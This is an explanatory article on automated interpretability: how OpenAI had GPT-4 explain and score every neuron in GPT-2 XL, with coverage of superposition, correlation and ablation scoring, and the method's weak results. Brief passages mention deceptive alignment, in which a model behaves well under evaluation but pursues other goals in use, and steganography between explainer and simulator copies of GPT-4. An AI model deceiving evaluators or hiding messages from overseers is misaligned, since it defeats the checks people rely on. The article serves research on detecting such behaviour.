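# How newer language models are used to explain older ones, and what developers still do not understand

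## Neurons, activations and why a model's makers cannot read them

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to explain the inner workings of other language models. One model reads examples of what a small part of a second model does and writes a sentence describing it, and researchers then usually test how well that sentence fits. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, which the company had released four years earlier (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the wider study of how trained networks turn inputs into outputs.

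The field exists because developers train language models instead of writing them as lists of instructions. A programmer who wants to know why a conventional program did something can look for the line responsible, because somebody wrote it. A language model starts as a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, set to random values. A training program runs text through the model and repeatedly nudges the numbers in whichever direction would have made the actual next word more likely. The resulting abilities are learned rather than designed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

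GPT-2 is a convenient example because OpenAI published its details in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI trained it on about 40 gigabytes of text from some 8 million web documents, and the largest version has 1,542 million parameters. Anyone with a copy can print them all, but they have no labels. If a parameter equals 0.0317, its makers can't tell from that value whether the model uses it for French verbs, for closing brackets or for both.

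### From a sentence to activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually get their own token, and rare ones are split into several. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its only task is to take up to 1,024 tokens of text and assign each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of 1,600 numbers. The list then passes through 48 layers, one after another, and each layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "bank" can come to differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. The other part, the feed-forward part, contains the neurons. For a single neuron, the formula that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives for the feed-forward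 part comes down to this:

a = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the token's current list of 1,600 numbers (rescaled to a standard size) and w is the neuron's own list of 1,600 weights. The model multiplies the two lists pair by pair, sums the products and adds a fixed offset, b. The function σ then leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero: 3 becomes 2.996, and −3 becomes −0.004. The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that token. The model then multiplies a second list of 1,600 weights by a and adds the product to the token's list, where later layers can use it. A neuron therefore consists of about 3,200 weights, half of which determine when it activates and half how it changes the token's list.

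GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 6,400 neurons in each layer, according to *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024). Its 48 layers have 307,200 neurons in total, the number GPT-4 had to explain in 2023. These neurons have about 983 million weights, nearly two thirds of the model's total.

Take the sentence "My cat sleeps all day." It has six tokens, counting the full stop. Two neurons might produce the following activations, which are invented for illustration:

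| Token | My | cat | sleeps | all | day | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Neuron B | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 7.8 |

Neuron A is strongly active on "cat" and neuron B on the full stop. A could be a neuron for cats, for pets, for animals, for words that follow "my" or for the second word of a sentence, since these would all fit the same numbers. More text is needed to decide between them. This one short sentence produces more than 1.8 million activations across the model, so there is plenty of data, but it is hard to work out what the activations mean.

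### Reading neurons by hand

Before 2023, researchers mostly interpreted neurons themselves. They usually ran a large collection of texts or images through a network, picked out the examples that most activated a given neuron, and guessed what those examples had in common. Careful researchers then tested the guess.

The most thorough work of this kind concerned InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that after thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, they believed that most neurons, or failing that, other directions in the space of activations, were understandable (a direction is a particular mixture of neurons). Their main example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Besides examining the images that activated these neurons most, they drew artificial curves and checked that the neurons responded to them.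 They also rotated pictures and found that as one neuron stopped responding, another, tuned to the next angle, started. Finally, they traced the weights that feed the curve neurons and set the weights of a replacement by hand, which behaved much like the original. This is about as strong as evidence for the meaning of a neuron gets, but it took a great deal of labour for one family.

InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which Distill, the online journal that published this research, described as "still on a scale that a group effort could attack". GPT-2 XL has thirty times as many. At ten minutes a neuron, far less than the curve detectors received, one person working full time would need about 25 years to get through them, and GPT-2 was already a small model by 2023. OpenAI said it automated the job because manual inspection is hard to apply to networks with tens or hundreds of billions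 of parameters. Nick Cammarata, who had helped to read InceptionV1 by hand, had the initial idea of giving the work to GPT-4. The catalogues have since grown much larger. In November 2026 Neuronpedia, a website that publishes data on the insides of models, announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

People can also misread a neuron, even when the pattern seems obvious. Some studies relied on a quick look at each one. For example, *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, used blinded human judgements to estimate what share of neurons seemed to match an understandable concept. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment on BERT, an earlier language model, in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples. They also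 note that top examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for directions that a researcher picks arbitrarily. People readily find themes, and they tend to find ones they already have words for. A language model that does the same job from the same examples can make the same errors.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons also have no single theme. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether a subtle likeness between cats and cars explained this, and found none. The neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and separately to shiny car fronts. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron in a language model that might respond to city names, date formats and pieces of computer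 code.

A polysemantic neuron is hard to describe, and its connections are harder. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can examine these one at a time. This problem seems to be normal in large language models, where Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it "actually seems rare" for a neuron to correspond to one clean concept.

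Their paper also set out what became the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. Olah and colleagues had seen something similar in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network needs one fewer neuron to represent both.

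Elhage and colleagues studied the effect in isolation by training very small networks to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then recover all five. The outcome depended on how often each feature was present. When features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

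Features packed this way interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so switching on one feature at strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. The two farther corners get a reading of −0.81, which the network removes by setting negative values to zero. Interference matters less when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. If each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the rest, any two particular features coincide only once in a hundred cases. Larger networks also have much more room. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A layer of 6,400 neurons could therefore, in principle, hold far more than 6,400 concepts.

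If networks represent more features than they have neurons, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) presents this as a pigeonhole argument, since the features cannot each have their own neuron.

Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy result. Polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, may also have another cause. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and others, who showed that the random values at the start of training can leave some neurons polysemantic even when there are more neurons than features. In that case, a polysemantic neuron is partly an accident and does not prove that the network was short of space. Sharkey and colleagues, reviewing the field in early 2025, still could not say whether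 superposition is fundamentally true or merely a useful way to think.

The hypothesis gave researchers a practical reason to stop explaining neurons. If the real units are overlapping patterns, a short sentence about one neuron describes an arbitrary mixture, however capable the explainer. From 2023 many groups therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, small extra networks designed to separate the patterns. The case for studying neurons has since partly recovered. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from those autoencoders.

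### What it would mean to understand a model

People who say that nobody understands language models, or that researchers have begun to, can mean different things by "understand". The most modest meaning is knowing what activates a part of the model. For neuron B in the table above, that would be a statement such as "active on full stops", which a researcher can check by running new text through the model and seeing whether the activations match. OpenAI's 2023 explanations were of this kind.

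Knowing when a neuron activates is not enough to know what it causes. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a running count of sentences, and its activations would look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting the neuron's activation to zero and checking whether the model stops predicting capitals. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses one test for whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that an explanation picks out, and another for whether the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept in the explanation.

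Interventions can also miss parts of a model's computation. Sharkey and colleagues describe a common intervention in which a researcher runs a model on "the capital of Italy is", copies some of the activations into a run on "the capital of France is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, those activations carry whatever differs between the two prompts. The experiment does not show how the model processes what the prompts share, such as how it comes to name a city at all.

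The most demanding sense is being able to predict the whole model's behaviour, including on inputs that nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues adopt a similar definition: using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it more precisely. This sense bears most directly on safety, since a finite set of tests cannot cover every situation a model will meet in public use. An accurate sentence about what activates each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons would still fall well short of it, because such sentences would leave out what the neurons cause and how they work together. OpenAI also warned that even its high-scoring explanations might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. The strictest form of prediction is a mathematical proof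 that a model will behave in a certain way on every input of a given kind. By early 2025 researchers had proved bounds on the accuracy of a transformer (the type of network that GPT-2 is) with a single layer, trained on an artificial task, though Sharkey and colleagues say this was done "with great difficulty".

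## May 2023: how GPT-4 was made to explain and score the neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI wanted to look inside its models because it might be difficult, the company wrote, to tell from a model's outputs whether it uses biased rules of thumb or engages in deception. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes the paper on a particularly important case, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as intended during evaluation but would pursue different goals once in use. Such a model would pass the evaluations, so developers would have to examine its internal workings to detect the problem.

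The project was also part of a wider plan to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI called this automation the third pillar of its approach. Researchers can replace an explainer model with a better one, so OpenAI expected the explanations to improve at the pace of AI development. But the models that need explaining also grow, and OpenAI reported that its technique worked poorly on larger ones.

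GPT-2 was a practical model to explain because it was small enough for OpenAI to cover every neuron, and because its public release let anyone run it and check an explanation. It was also far weaker than GPT-4, so the experiment avoided a problem that arises when a developer audits its most capable model, which is the use OpenAI had in mind. The explainer must be able to follow what that model is doing, but if it is just as capable, the developer may have no more reason to trust it than to trust the model under audit. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, the researchers hoped that smaller, trustworthy models could either manage a full audit or teach people enough to design better auditing methods. The experiment could not test that hope because it used a strong model to explain a weak one.

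*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), distinguishes three roles in the method. The subject model, here GPT-2 XL, contains the neurons to be explained. The explainer model writes the explanations, and the simulator uses them to predict activations. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

### Writing an explanation

OpenAI first ran text through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the text consisted of 60,000 random excerpts from the model's training data, each 64 tokens (roughly 50 words) long. That is 3.84 million tokens, or about 1.2 trillion activations across the model's 307,200 neurons. For each neuron, OpenAI then selected the five excerpts with the highest activations on any single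 token. Atkinson and Feucht describe the same procedure but give the figures as 50,000 texts and the top 20.

OpenAI chose the strongest examples deliberately. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), it found that the top five gave the best scores, while adding more made little difference and including weaker activations made the scores worse. A neuron's strongest examples are more likely to share an obvious theme, which makes them easier for GPT-4 to explain. However, GPT-4 wrote its explanations without seeing any examples of what moderately activates the neuron.

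Raw activations are awkward to put in a prompt because one neuron may peak at 6 and another at 40. OpenAI converted them to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 for the neuron's highest activation in the excerpts and 0 for anything negative. The cat neuron from the earlier table has activations of 0.0, 6.2, 0.9, −0.1, 0.0 and 0.1 on "My cat sleeps all day." If 6.2 is its maximum, GPT-4 receives 0, 10, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The prompt lists each token on its own line, followed by a tab and its number.

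The instructions describe a neuron as something that looks for one particular thing in a short document. They call for a single sentence on what that thing is, without lists of example words. OpenAI put three worked examples, each with two short excerpts and an explanation, before the neuron to be explained. In one example, both excerpts come from film reviews. The activation is highest on "arrest" in "massive cardiac arrest" and on the second half of "vertigo", and the explanation is "words related to physical medical conditions". The prompt ends with "this neuron activates for", which GPT-4 has to complete.

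Lee and colleagues reran the explanation step with OpenAI's code and found that this format, which lists a number after every token, takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. Their prompts averaged 2,338 tokens, including the worked examples. At that length, GPT-4 would have to read about 720 million tokens to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL once, before any scoring starts. The format also gives every neuron a one-sentence explanation, even if the neuron has two unrelated meanings or no describable meaning at all.

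### Predicting activations from the explanation

GPT-4's explanations might be fluent but wrong, and nobody could check 307,200 of them by hand. According to Bills and colleagues, William Saunders, one of the project's two leaders, came up with the initial way to test them automatically. The simulator receives the explanation and some new excerpts, then predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on the same scale from 0 to 10, without seeing the real activations. If the explanation is good, the predictions should resemble the real activations.

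OpenAI used one prompt per excerpt instead of one per token. With a separate prompt for each token, ten excerpts of 64 tokens would have taken 640 prompts per neuron, or nearly 200 million for the whole of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's prompt lists the excerpt's tokens with the word "unknown" after each one instead of a number. In the worked examples before this list, the entries also start as "unknown" but change to real numbers partway through, so the simulator gives some probability, at every position, to a number coming next. GPT-4 does not need to write anything, because the software only reads the probabilities it assigns to each number from 0 to 10 after each token.

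It then combines these into an expected value:

s = (0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + … + 10·p₁₀) / (p₀ + p₁ + … + p₁₀)

Here p₀ is the probability of "0", p₁ that of "1", and so on. Suppose GPT-4 assigns 60 per cent to "unknown", 16 per cent to "9", and 8 per cent each to "0", "8" and "10". The probabilities of the numbers add up to 40 per cent. Dividing each by that total gives two fifths for "9" and a fifth for each of the others, so the expected value is 7.2. Without the chance of a zero it would be 9, so the prediction reflects the simulator's uncertainty.

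The shortcut requires access to the simulator's probabilities. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4, the simulator that had produced the original scores, because OpenAI's public interface did not supply its probabilities. They used the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct instead. Some later versions of the method don't use these probabilities. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, has Google's Gemini Flash write out the predicted numbers directly, still from 0 to 10.

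### Turning the predictions into a score

The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations and the simulated ones:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

In this formula, aᵢ is the neuron's real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the real and simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative score means one tends to rise where the other falls.

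As an invented example, suppose a neuron activates mainly on colour words. One simulation uses the explanation "names of colours", and another uses the broader "descriptions of painting things":

| Token | She | painted | red | and | blue | boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Simulation from "names of colours" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Simulation from "descriptions of painting things" | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

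The real activations average 2.5, so their differences from the average are −2.5, −2.5, 5.5, −2.5, 3.5 and −1.5. The first simulation averages 2, with differences of −2, −2, 7, −2, 1 and −2. Multiplying the two lists pair by pair and adding the products gives 60. The squared differences add up to 63.5 for the real activations and 66 for the simulation, and 60 divided by the square root of 63.5 × 66 is about 0.93. For the broader explanation, the products add up to 20 and the simulation's squared differences add up to 33.3, so the same calculation gives about 0.43.

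Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the real activations that the simulation can account for when rescaled as well as possible. That share is 86 per cent for the first simulation and 19 per cent for the second. Even a score of 0.8 corresponds to only 64 per cent. Large activations also count for much more than small ones. The token "red" alone contributes 38.5 of the first simulation's 60, so a simulator that gets the peaks right can still score well if it is less accurate on the rest.

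Correlation does not depend on scale. If the first simulation had been (0, 0, 18, 0, 6, 0), each of its differences from the average would have doubled. The top and bottom of the fraction would both have doubled, so the score would still be 0.93. Adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change the score either, because the average rises by that amount. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, states the general rule that multiplying a simulation by any positive number and adding any constant leaves the score unchanged. OpenAI needed a measure like this because an explanation such as "names of colours" doesn't indicate whether the neuron peaks at 6 or at 40. But this also means that a high score is not evidence that the predicted activations are the right size.

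OpenAI also pools the tokens of all the excerpts before calculating the correlation, instead of averaging a separate score for each excerpt. The choice of excerpts is therefore important, because an explanation can score higher if it helps predict which excerpts activate the neuron, as well as which tokens do so within an excerpt.

### Random texts and top-activating texts

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two sets of excerpts on which OpenAI scored explanations. The random-only set has five excerpts chosen at random. The top-and-random set has five that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. The explainer did not receive these strongly activating excerpts, so the simulator can't do well merely because the explanation repeats details from them.

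Random text is the more natural test, but most neurons are seldom active. If a neuron activates on one token in a thousand, and its activations are scattered evenly, there is a 73 per cent chance that it activates on none of the 320 tokens in five random excerpts. The score would then depend on tiny fluctuations around zero. Including top-activating excerpts ensures that there are activations to predict, which makes the scores vary less.

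It also changes what a score measures. A random-only score measures how well an explanation predicts the neuron's activations in ordinary text, while a top-and-random score mostly measures how well it predicts the strongest activations and distinguishes them from ordinary text. OpenAI therefore claimed that explanations scoring at least 0.8 account, according to GPT-4, for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

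The two can differ a lot for a polysemantic neuron. If a neuron responds strongly to cats and less strongly to cars, its top excerpts may all be about cats. The explanation "cats" could then get a top-and-random score close to 1, because five random excerpts will rarely mention a car. Atkinson and Feucht present this as part of the mixed set's purpose. A polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation, and the mixed set lets researchers test the method as if that problem were already solved.

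A neuron's strongest activations may be only a small part of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero one at a time and measured the effect on its classifications. On average, the 0.2 per cent of images that most activated a neuron accounted for about 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top tenth for 31 per cent. The proportions could be different in a language model, but an explanation can still be right about the excerpts that most activate a neuron and miss most of its influence.

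An explanation can also score above zero on the mixed set by identifying the right kind of text but not the right words. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on a quarter of the tokens in five legal documents, and zero on the rest of their tokens and on all tokens in five random excerpts. A simulator that predicted the same value for every token in the legal documents, and zero for the random excerpts, would score 0.38 without distinguishing active words from inactive ones. If the neuron activated on only one token in each legal document, the same simulation would score 0.09.

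Chen calculated the highest average score that flat predictions of this kind could get on 400 of OpenAI's neurons. Using the true average activation for each excerpt, they scored 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. The comparison favors the flat predictions, because GPT-4 had only the explanation to work from. An explanation that correctly names the kind of text may still deserve credit, because it has got something right. But on these excerpts, a score of 0.2 or 0.3 does not show that an explanation identifies the right tokens.

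Explanations that are too broad can score well for a related reason. EleutherAI, a research group, discusses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers these cases, but also covers other uses, such as "bus stop". It loses points only if the scoring excerpts contain one of those other uses. The top-activating excerpts were selected for the uses that activate the feature, and 320 tokens of random text will often contain no "stop" at all.

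 EleutherAI concludes that simulation scoring favours recall (covering all the text that activates the feature) over precision (leaving out the text that does not).

### Checking the score

GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, so it could in principle write an explanation that means little to a person but leads another copy of GPT-4 to predict the right tokens. Atkinson and Feucht call this concern steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. OpenAI tested for it by having people judge the explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. This is good evidence that hidden messages are not the general reason for high scores.

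Oikarinen and Weng point out that an explanation can still score well if the explainer and the simulator make the same mistake about a concept, so they recommend using different models for the two jobs. Human judges don't fully solve this problem, because a person who reads the same few excerpts may find the same mistaken theme in them.

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real neuron, so OpenAI also created "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns designed around a known explanation. Researchers can compare GPT-4's explanation of a puzzle directly with the correct one, without using a simulator. Lee and colleagues later used 19 of these puzzles to compare prompts, but that is a small sample, and such tidy patterns may be easier to explain than real neurons.

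Human ratings and puzzles both concern when a neuron activates. To test whether an explanation also captures the neuron's effect on the model, OpenAI used ablation scoring. Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what changes. Researchers run GPT-2 normally and record the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. They run it again with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions, and a third time with the neuron fixed at its average activation, so that it no longer carries any information about the text. The score compares the two disturbances:

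ablation score = 1 − D(simulation) / D(average)

D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the normal run. This divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. If fixing the neuron at its average produces a divergence of 0.010 and the simulation produces 0.002, the score is 0.8. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that disturbs the model as much as the fixed average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

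Scale matters here, unlike in the correlation score. Replacing a real activation of 0.9 with a 9 could badly distort the model's output, even if the predictions rise and fall in the right places. So researchers first have to convert the simulator's 0-to-10 scale into the neuron's own units. Chen notes that OpenAI's method includes this calibration step, which doesn't change the correlation score as long as higher predictions still correspond to higher activations.

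A high ablation score means that the explanation predicts the neuron's activations well enough for simulated ones to replace them, but it does not show what the neuron contributes to the model. For OpenAI's full-stop neuron, the explanation "active on full stops" could get a perfect score whichever function the neuron has, because the simulated activations would be correct and the rest of GPT-2 would use them as usual.

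Ablation scoring also takes more compute, because researchers have to rerun the subject model with altered activations for each explanation, whereas correlation scoring needs only activations they have already recorded. Atkinson and Feucht describe ablation as the gold standard in the paper, but OpenAI found correlation a reasonable proxy and used it for most of the work, although a correlation score can still be wrong for an individual neuron.

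## What the 2023 explanations got right, where they failed, and the first outside tests

GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, but few of these explanations predicted the neurons' activations well. Bills and colleagues found over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 per cent of the total, whose explanations scored at least 0.8. A group at Stanford University later counted about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent. According to Atkinson and Feucht, even a score of 0.718 was higher than roughly 98.5 per cent of neurons received. If that share holds across the whole model, about 4,600 neurons scored higher than 0.718.

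The average score was 0.15. OpenAI also had contractors write explanations, which averaged 0.18, according to *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to Explain AI"), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activations, and 0.18 for about 3 per cent. People did only slightly better than GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4's skill as a writer was not the main problem. The neurons may still have had short descriptions, because the human explanations were also scored using a simulator. According to the slides, even an accurate explanation gets a low score if the simulator is weak.

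OpenAI called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, where the model has not yet combined much information from the surrounding text. Many probably respond to particular words or parts of words. For example, one neuron in layer 5 activates on words ending in "amy". A sentence can describe such a neuron almost perfectly, but researchers learn little about how GPT-2 works from that description.

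### What GPT-4 recognised and what it missed

Some of the successes were less trivial. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, shows a neuron in layer 5 that GPT-4 described as responding to citations. The neuron's real activations matched that description, for instance on a reference to the Testament of Moses. Another neuron responds to descriptive comparisons, especially similes. InfoQ's *OpenAI is Using GPT-4 to Explain Neurons' Behavior in GPT-2* (2023) mentions a neuron for phrases related to certainty and confidence.

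A sensible explanation could still get a middling score. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to words and phrases about performing actions correctly or properly, which fits an excerpt such as "if their applications are executed properly". That explanation scored 0.42, so it accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the neuron's activity.

The Taiwanese slides also show two clear failures. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", an explanation that scored 0.14. A person who looked at the same neuron saw that it activates after a spelling mistake. GPT-4 described the other as responding to numbers, ordinal terms and possessive constructions, while the human explanation was that it activates when a pattern breaks. In both cases the active tokens have little in common, and the clue is in the text before them. Almost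 any word can follow a spelling mistake, so looking for a theme among the active words produces a vague list. GPT-4 did sometimes notice relations to earlier text, since it correctly described another neuron as responding to repeated words or an evolving sequence of words.

To find neurons that depend on context, OpenAI's researchers built a lookup table for each neuron with its average activation on every token, ignoring the rest of the text. If the table predicts a neuron's activations badly, the surrounding text probably matters, and the neuron isn't mostly responding to particular tokens. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, found many of the less trivial neurons this way, including neurons for similes.

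Explanations were also often too broad, as Leo Gao was the first to notice. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* likewise describes OpenAI's explanations as favoring general categories where a narrower one would fit the examples better.

Jeff Wu, who led the project with William Saunders, discussed the failures with TechCrunch in May 2023. According to a Korean version of the article on Mobiinside, many neurons were active on five or six different things with no discernible pattern, and sometimes GPT-4 could not find a pattern that was there. A better explainer could solve the second problem, but it would not help with the first if a neuron has no single theme.

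### Puzzles with known answers

OpenAI's neuron puzzles help separate the two problems because every puzzle has a known answer. In one, the pattern marks an unexpected word in a common idiom, such as "spoon" in "kill two birds with one spoon" (an invented example). An explainer has to know the idiom and notice that the expected word is missing.

Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write three explanations for each of the 19 puzzles. They used another model to convert the explanations and the correct answers into lists of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Using OpenAI's original prompt, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.842 and GPT-4 0.856. On randomly chosen real neurons, GPT-3.5's explanations had a similarity of 0.817 to the ones OpenAI had published, so even rather different explanations seem to score high. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing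 explainers than for counting correct answers, and an average of about 0.85 does not mean that a model solved 85 per cent of the puzzles.

Atkinson and Feucht describe a larger test of this kind from *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language With Language Models* (2023), by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and others. The researchers built artificial modules that respond to a text according to how close it is to a known phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". A language model then read the short strings that most activated each module and tried to recover the phrase. It recovered 88 per cent of the phrases, and about 67 per cent when the researchers restricted the available text or added a lot of noise. The text came from the same dataset as the phrases, which may have made the task easier, but the results show that language models in 2023 could often find a theme if there was one. This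 makes it more likely that many of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly because they had no single theme, or one that was harder to put into words.

### What raised and lowered the scores

OpenAI varied almost every part of the method. Stronger explainer models wrote better explanations, but Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Larger simulators also predicted activations better, though they did not reach human performance. Increasing the size of the subject model had a stronger effect and sharply lowered scores.

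If developers use a larger explainer on a larger subject model, the larger subject could therefore lower scores more than the larger explainer raises them. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain, and scores fell with depth within GPT-2 XL. Larger models usually have more layers, so this could account for part of the decline in scores as subject models grow.

Readers disagreed about whether the problem was fundamental. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *New OpenAI Paper*, one commenter argued that a larger model uses more sophisticated algorithms, so an explainer would need proportionally more intelligence to analyse them. Another replied that researchers can break any computation into small pieces. A neuron in a late layer may do something complicated, but its own contribution could be simple to someone who already understands all the earlier layers. The reply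 is plausible, but it does not apply to OpenAI's method, which explains each neuron directly from the text without using what earlier layers do. The discussion also includes a forecast that GPT-6 could probably explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5, and an objection that such explanations might not exist for every neuron. A third participant wrote that for now the approach "basically doesn't work".

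Revising the explanations helped. OpenAI asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, ran them through GPT-2, and had GPT-4 rewrite the explanation using the new activations. In an example from the Taiwanese slides, GPT-4 first described a neuron as responding to "all", a word that appeared in the neuron's top excerpts. But the neuron was not strongly active on some new text containing "all", so GPT-4 revised the explanation to "not all".

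Changing the subject model itself also raised scores. OpenAI trained new models with different activation functions (σ in the formula for a neuron). Gabriel Goh, another of the researchers, suggested a sparse function, which leaves fewer neurons active at a time. Neurons that respond to fewer things should be easier to describe. However, developers have to choose the activation function before training, so this change could not make GPT-2 or GPT-4 easier to explain.

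Explaining directions, or mixtures of neurons, instead of single neurons made the largest difference. Suppose one neuron responds to both cats and cars, with activations of 6 and 5, and another responds only to cars, with an activation of 5. Subtracting the second from the first gives a mixture that responds only to cats, with an activation of 6. If features overlap as the superposition hypothesis describes, many useful mixtures like this should exist.

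OpenAI looked for them by repeatedly adjusting both the explanation and the direction. It started with a random direction, v, which assigns a weight to each neuron in the layer. The direction's activation on token i is v · aᵢ, where aᵢ is the list of the neurons' activations on that token. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for this direction and predicted its activations, sᵢ. The software then held the predictions fixed and changed the weights to increase

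r(v) = correlation of v · aᵢ with sᵢ

Because r changes smoothly with the weights, the software could calculate which small change to each weight would raise the score. It made those changes, GPT-4 explained the new direction, and the process repeated.

In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. This was strong evidence that a layer can contain something describable even when its neurons score poorly. But the comparison was uneven, because the search adjusted each direction to fit its explanation, whereas GPT-4 had to explain each neuron as it was. A high score also does not mean that GPT-2 uses the direction for anything, or that a set of such directions would cover everything the layer does.

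### The limits that OpenAI stated

OpenAI listed among the limits of its method that it asked for short explanations, while some neurons may be impossible to describe briefly. If a neuron responds to six unrelated things, GPT-4 could name one and miss the rest, or choose a phrase vague enough to cover all six. Later methods have tried to avoid this by giving the explainer more than one attempt. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, uses several cooperating agents to look for a neuron's separate meanings, and its explanations predict activations significantly better than single-pass explanations do.

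A neuron might also stand for a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. This would be hard to recognise, because a neuron with many meanings, or a simple neuron that GPT-4 had explained badly, could get the same low score. OpenAI found many neurons that seemed interesting to its researchers but that GPT-4 could not explain well. A low score is therefore weak evidence about the neuron itself. This matters for safety because a developer cannot assume that something is unimportant just because the explainer model failed to describe it.

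Because the explanations describe what a neuron's activity correlates with rather than what causes it, they may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Suppose a neuron is active on medical words in ordinary web pages because it responds to a few word endings that are common in medicine. The explanation "medical words" could score well on those pages but fail on a chemistry textbook, where chemical terms may have the same endings. A developer who wanted to predict how a model would behave in an unusual situation would therefore need the explanation in the very conditions where it is least reliable.

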